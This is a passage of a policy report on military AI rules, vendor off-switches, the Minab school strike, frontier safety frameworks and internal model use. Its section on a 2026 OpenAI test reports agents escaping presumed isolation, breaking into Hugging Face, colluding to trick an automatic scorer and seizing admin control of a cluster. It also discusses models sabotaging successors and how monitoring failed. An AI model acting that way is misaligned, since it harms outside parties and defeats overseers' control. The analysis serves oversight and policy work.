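A larger disagreement is about whether the directive should cover more software. It covers only weapon systems, and excludes cyber capabilities. It would therefore not cover a military version of the utility's agent, even one that could cut off a base's water. It probably also excludes much of the software that finds targets and passes them to a missile crew. CSIS argues that the decision to strike is increasingly made in this software, so the definition should include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a missile or in a command centre.

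CSIS would go further and include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that only recommends targets would fall outside the first definition if a person really decides, but inside this broader one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that people do not share a meaning for "autonomous weapons" but would update the present definitions instead of starting again.

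The broad version could overwhelm the senior officials with reviews of mapping tools and scheduling programs. A workable compromise would be to require realistic testing and monitoring for all targeting software and to reserve senior review for software that acts without approval.

Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know what the update will contain. In June, Senator Gallego's office published questions asking the defense secretary how the update would prevent attacks on US troops. It also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn an ally against hosting US forces. An ordinary error rate would not measure that risk, because the enemy would choose the time and place.

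### Who can switch a model off

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. The condition about knowledge and approval may apply only to modifications, in which case a company could not keep an off switch even with permission. Nguyen and Horowitz read it as applying to all three actions, which seems more sensible.

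The rule covers what a company can do, as well as what its contract allows. A vendor that runs a model in its own data centre can always turn it off. The government could forbid this by contract, but the surest way to comply with the rule is to install a copy on the government's own closed network. The government would then face the problems of isolated deployments, including late updates and a vendor that cannot see the model's errors.

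The rule followed a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop two contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the argument that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons.

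But restricting how a model may be used is different from being able to shut it down. A company could accept every lawful use and still be able to shut its model down, or it could forbid certain uses without being able to enforce the ban. It is also unclear whether a model trained to refuse some requests would "prevent use" of itself. Nguyen points out that the memorandum does not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides which uses are acceptable.

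There is a strong case for keeping a model available during military operations. Suppose a ship's crew uses a model to sort radar warnings. If the vendor withdraws it during an attack because of a fault in some other task, the crew could lose accurate warnings. The vendor could not weigh that danger because it would not know where the ship was or what the crew was doing. Hackers could also target an off switch in a vendor's office, and a vendor might threaten to use it in a contract dispute.

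The drawback is that a vendor who discovers a dangerous fault can no longer shut down the model directly. The vendor may well find the fault first, from other customers' reports. If the fault makes 1 in 100 outputs wrong and a unit relies on 200 outputs a day, each day between discovery and shutdown adds two errors. With an off switch, the vendor could cut the delay to a few minutes.

The government could keep sole authority to suspend a model and still avoid most of that harm. Contracts could require the vendor to report a serious fault within hours, and name an official who must suspend the model or explain in writing why not. The unit would also need a substitute, since no official will suspend a model that troops cannot do without. NSPM-11 helps by directing agencies to bring in models from several vendors. But its public text contains no duty to warn. It defines "AI incident response"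 but never uses the term again, though the classified annex may.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company that worries about losing its contract may hesitate to say that its model is unsafe, so agencies should make clear that a warning never counts against the company that gives it.

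### Reporting bills in the Senate

A bill from October 2026 would create part of the missing duty. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, introduced by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

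Companies would have to disclose their security measures, who can access a model's weights, and any past evasion of safeguards or unprompted autonomous action. They would confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still correct. They would have to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material weakness or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding the issue to be material.

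In the example above, 14 more errors would occur in seven days, and the seven-day limit would start only once the company had decided that the fault was material. The bill is mainly about espionage and sabotage, which may explain the slower limit for faults. A shorter limit for any fault that could cause deaths would suit high-consequence deployments better. The contract threshold could also exempt a small company whose model does a dangerous job. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so outsiders would gain little directly.

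According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would put the directive's review process into law, require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and set up a repository for failures and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and in mid-2026 the Senate text had no clear path to becoming law. Including near misses would make the repository especially useful, because a unit that almost attacks the wrong building has the same reasons to stay silent as the utility's neighbours, and far more legal power to do so.

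### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a personal newsletter, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. NOTUS describes the attack as a mistaken US strike on a school that was labelled as a military facility in records. President Trump at first blamed Iran.

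The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the results. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

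Outsiders know that the strike happened and that it killed a great many children, but they have only reports about the cause. In the most detailed of these, relayed by Erfan, officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond this, since AI is one of four factors and the Pentagon has published no conclusion. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) adds that US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media, so this needs confirmation from a source not party to the war.

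The AI system at issue is Maven, Palantir's targeting software, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. Maven's exact role in this strike is not public. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

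| Account | Status | Step at fault if it is true | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and images were out of date | Reported, from unnamed officials | Mapping the setting, and monitoring it for changes | A recent image for every fixed target before approval |
| Staffing cuts weakened the protection of civilians | Reported, from unnamed officials | Governance, and keeping an independent safeguard | No more targets in a day than the remaining staff can check |
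| Staff relied too much on AI | Reported, from unnamed officials | Limits on authority, and human approval | More time, separate evidence, and tests with planted false targets |
| Maven was not at fault | Palantir's position | Data, approval or staffing, outside the software | An independent assessor with access to Maven's logs |

These accounts can all be true. If Maven correctly displayed an old record that called the building a military site, the software worked as Palantir designed it, and staff could have trusted the record too much. A more accurate model would not have helped in that case, because the mistake was already in the data. The design might also be partly at fault if the screen didn't show how old the image was.

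The staffing cuts could matter more than they seem to. As an invented example, suppose 2 of 1,000 targets are wrong because of old records, and civilian-protection staff check all of them and catch 90% of the wrong ones. On average, 0.2 wrong targets go undetected. If cuts leave enough staff to check only a fifth of the list, the average rises to about 1.6, eight times as many, with the same software and records. Lack of time is a less convincing excuse for not checking a fixed building, because staff can do that before a war begins.

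The June rule change can't have caused the strike, because the 2024 framework was still formally in force in February. That framework allowed AI to help identify civilians before a strike only if it had been rigorously tested and was supervised by trained people. If Maven did that job, the problem may have been a failure to follow the rule. Directive 3000.09's senior review would probably not have applied, because people reportedly chose the targets. CSIS's narrower definition would also exclude Maven for that reason.

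The Pentagon also expanded Maven's role before any findings were published. CSIS reports that in March, the month the investigation began, the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a more permanent place in the military's plans. That decision may have been under way long before the war. Still, an official who approves wider use of a system after a possible failure should state in writing why the evidence is good enough, as the utility's general manager would have to.

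Much of the evidence about Minab would reveal how US forces choose targets, so the Pentagon has grounds to keep some of it secret. But it could publish the date of the last image anyone checked, the number of people who reviewed the target, how long they spent on it, and whether anyone objected. Those four facts would greatly help to establish which row of the table is right.

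## Managing models used only by their developers or selected partners

A developer's staff have usually worked with a model for some time before it reaches an army or a water utility. During that time, the model may be writing the company's code and running experiments on its network, though people tend to think of it as unfinished because no customer has it yet. Some models never leave the company, and others go only to a few selected customers.

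### Which risks remain inside the company

Keeping a model private mainly reduces misuse by strangers. Suppose one person in a million wants help to build a weapon. A public service with 10 million users would have about ten such users, while a company with 5,000 staff has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of employing one such person. But that employee could be more dangerous than any of the ten users, because a company's internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its public product.

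| Risk | Effect of keeping the model private | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by strangers | Much lower, unless someone steals the model | Checks on staff and a record of what they ask |
| Damage to the developer's own systems | Often higher, because staff give the model wide access and switch off safeguards for research | Limits on authority |
| Errors or sabotage in building the next model | Unchanged or higher | Human review of the model's changes to code and data |
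| Theft of the weights | Largely unchanged | Security strong enough for well-funded attackers |
| Faults that nobody notices | Higher, because fewer people use the model | Outside evaluators inside the company |

Selling a model as an online service hardly changes the risk that its weights will be stolen, because the developer keeps them on its own machines either way.

Only AI companies face the risk that a model will compromise its successor. A mistake by the utility's agent stays on the pump network, but a model that helps train its successor could pass on a fault, and could hide it if it also helps test the successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as a near-term concern, since AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate both their successors' training and the evidence about their safety.

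### What frontier safety frameworks contain

Developers' frontier safety frameworks match capability thresholds with safeguards and describe how the company decides whether to go ahead. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks and found that none specified an acceptable probability of harm.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company then committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has four thresholds:

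- The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- It can replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of that kind.
- People rely on it heavily and give it so much access that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.
- It can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

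Anthropic's safeguards against misuse involving existing weapons include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, red teams and protection of the model weights. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for problems.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry recommendations, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, because total risk depends on every developer. But it makes the strictest safeguards conditional on what competitors do, and a utility could not defend a lax error limit by pointing out that the next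 town's was worse.

Anthropic partly offsets this by publishing risk reports every three to six months. It promises to disclose in them when a model poses a large absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and a designated safety officer give final approval. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must also approve it. The chief executive has an obvious interest in approving, so for most decisions this process does not meet the standard of having an approving official who gains nothing from approval.

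### How frameworks and laws treat internal use

Anthropic's risk reports cover every public model but only some internal ones. An internal model qualifies if it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Once the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime.

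Outside review is rarer still, because Anthropic must arrange it only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covering a model past the automated-research threshold leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The rules for reviewers are good because they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and require reviewers to publish their findings.

When a model crosses the research threshold therefore matters a great deal. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, which the policy defines as two years of normal progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold per year. Doubled speed would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

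Anthropic may be close to this threshold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated the company's pace of progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. This doesn't prove that a model has crossed the threshold, because the policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. But because the range is so wide, the answer depends on judgement, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

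The 2025 versions of two other frameworks treated internal use differently. OpenAI's required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those with "critical" capability. Google DeepMind's extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reached its thresholds for AI research. This rule addresses internal use more directly because it applies when the company puts a model to work internally. Under all three frameworks, the developer decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

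According to the website Agentpedia (2026), OpenAI paused limited internal access to a model after failures in long-running work, then added new tests and monitoring.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency-services office a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. These summaries are confidential, so they help the state more than outside researchers.

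The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, and to tell the EU's AI Office how they use the model to develop and evaluate other models. They also agree to protect the weights against insiders, including the model itself. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of its recitals excludes a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The duties might therefore not cover a powerful research model that is never sold.

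### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents in environments that it wrongly assumed were isolated from the internet, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release and ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. Without being told to by anyone, the agents obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, and later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected.

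OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately helped one another to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their results.

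The test put strong pressure on the agents. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An agent that could not solve its task had no good way to say so and stop.

The outside investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI. The company limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, although the trouble began in May and continued until 19 July, and excluded the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the break-in and its own response. The investigators took no payment, but they could not query the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

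OpenAI's own account of the excluded matters is the fullest. An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, engineers made repairs and resumed the tests without knowing what the May observation meant. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sign. According to Fortune (2026), it did not yet know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with the tests.

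### When a test is a deployment

OpenAI had a sound reason for reducing the safeguards. It needed to know what the model could do, and a model that refuses to hack anything will look harmless in a hacking test. But testers need to replace each safeguard they remove from a model with one outside it. In this case the replacement was isolation, which nobody had shown to be reliable.

This test was more serious than most products by the three properties that distinguish deployments: the agents could do grave harm if they got out, they acted without approval, and outsiders could not examine them. Calling a use a "test" does not change what the agents can reach, so a developer should sort tests by the same grid as any other use and give this one strict treatment.

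The number of agents matters as well. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1200 ≈ 11%

If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented rate) of getting past the barrier around them, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. This calculation assumes that the agents work separately. If they can communicate, all of them can use a method that one discovers, so barriers between agents need as much attention as the barrier around them.

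A developer could require the following before such a test starts:

- Someone who did not design the test tries to reach the internet, and other agents, from an agent's account.
- Any unauthorised connection stops the whole test automatically, and only a named official can restart it.
- The agents can report that a task seems impossible, at no cost to their score.
- Every team that runs or monitors tests reports odd behaviour to one place.

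The second rule would have mattered most in June, when staff had an alert but were free to explain it away. It will also stop some harmless tests. Losing a day of testing is minor compared with a possible break-in at another company, but if false alarms came every week, staff would look for ways around the rule.

OpenAI says it is building more isolated environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring the agents' reasoning. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped test environments that summer. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

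The law does not yet fully cover models used only by their developers or selected partners. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. An escape counts as a reportable loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is designed to make a model attack its own developer.

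### Release to selected partners

Hugging Face's defence shows why a developer might want an option between keeping a model secret and releasing it to everyone. The company first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reports that their safeguards made them refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An attacker and a defender can ask the same question about the same flaw, and a classifier that sees only the question can't tell them apart, but checking who is asking can help. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

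Anthropic described its approach to choosing such users in 2024. Its page about the scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists two criteria, the partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. Vetting the partner compensates for the safeguards that the developer relaxes. In April 2026, the company applied the idea to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, to help them find and fix security holes. It promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days. Executive Order 14409 now also gives the government a say in choosing the trusted partners for the models that the order covers.

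If the water utility became a partner, its agreement should limit the model to a stated job, such as searching the pump controllers' software for flaws. Each user would need a separate account, because access can easily spread to outsiders. If each of 50 partners has a 1 in 100 chance per year of a stranger getting a login, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. The utility should also tell the developer about near misses, wrong answers and useful work that the model refused to do.

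Deciding when to widen access is harder. Suppose 50 partners complete 50,000 tasks without a serious error. By the formula for staged release, the developer should plan for up to 60 serious errors in the next million tasks. This estimate applies to the model's own mistakes if the new tasks resemble the old ones, but not to misuse, because the developer chose the partners for their honesty and their good behaviour doesn't show how other users will behave. Before general release, the developer needs separate evidence from red teams that its safeguards resist people who want to cause harm. A partner stage can still reduce misuse by giving defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool.

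### When access ends suddenly

Partners and customers also risk losing access to the model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the interruption to Anthropic's models at twenty days.

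Suppose the utility uses a model to sort 40 newly discovered software flaws a week, and the model is withdrawn. An analyst can handle ten a week. After twenty days, about 86 flaws would be waiting, and any of them could let an intruder reach a pump.

The utility cannot prevent such an order, but it could prepare by keeping a second vendor's model ready and running the same sample of flaws through both models every quarter to learn how much worse the substitute is. It should decide in advance which machines the analyst checks first. Above all, it should not give a limited-access model a job that has no manual fallback. These preparations would also help if the vendor went bankrupt or its data centre had a long power cut, which makes their cost easier to justify.

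A copy of the model on the utility's own machines would be harder for a vendor to cut off, but few developers would hand over the weights of a model they consider too dangerous to release. Partners will therefore mostly depend on a connection they don't control.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, which news reports tended to merge. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's own paragraph, in which the six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from a huge quantity of data. Postponing pretraining does not restrict a model that already exists, though other steps do.

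| Step | What Anthropic holds back | Estimated effect on the arrival of more dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next model | 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 2 to 4 weeks later, if it continues throughout |
| Pause until misuse classifiers improve | General release of new frontier models | No estimate |
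| Delay for more testing and monitoring | Full internal use of one frontier model | No estimate |

The estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are medians of very wide ranges. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the six-week delay has so little effect because research continues during it. When training starts in January, it can use any methods improved in the meantime. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

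The delay could still be useful. Amodei's stated aims were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and the forecast measures neither. Six weeks would be worthwhile if thieves could no longer copy the weights afterward. Amodei also said that the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory, which at least makes the restart depend on progress as well as a date. Outsiders would need to know what counts as satisfactory progress to judge whether Anthropic had achieved it.

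They would also need to know that the pause is real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Johnson reports that the company has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who may therefore be able to check. After an earlier slowdown, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

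The 14-day wait is more directly relevant to internal use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. The waits add up over successive models, but each delays progress by less than 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation. The proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

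A 14-day waiting period is a short time to find faults. At the utility's testing pace, it allows 2,016 trials, enough to show that an error rate is probably below 1.5 in 1,000. A developer can run trials much faster, but OpenAI needed about eight weeks to recognise what its agents were doing. A waiting period also would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it restricts a new model's use in research while testing continues, and the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.
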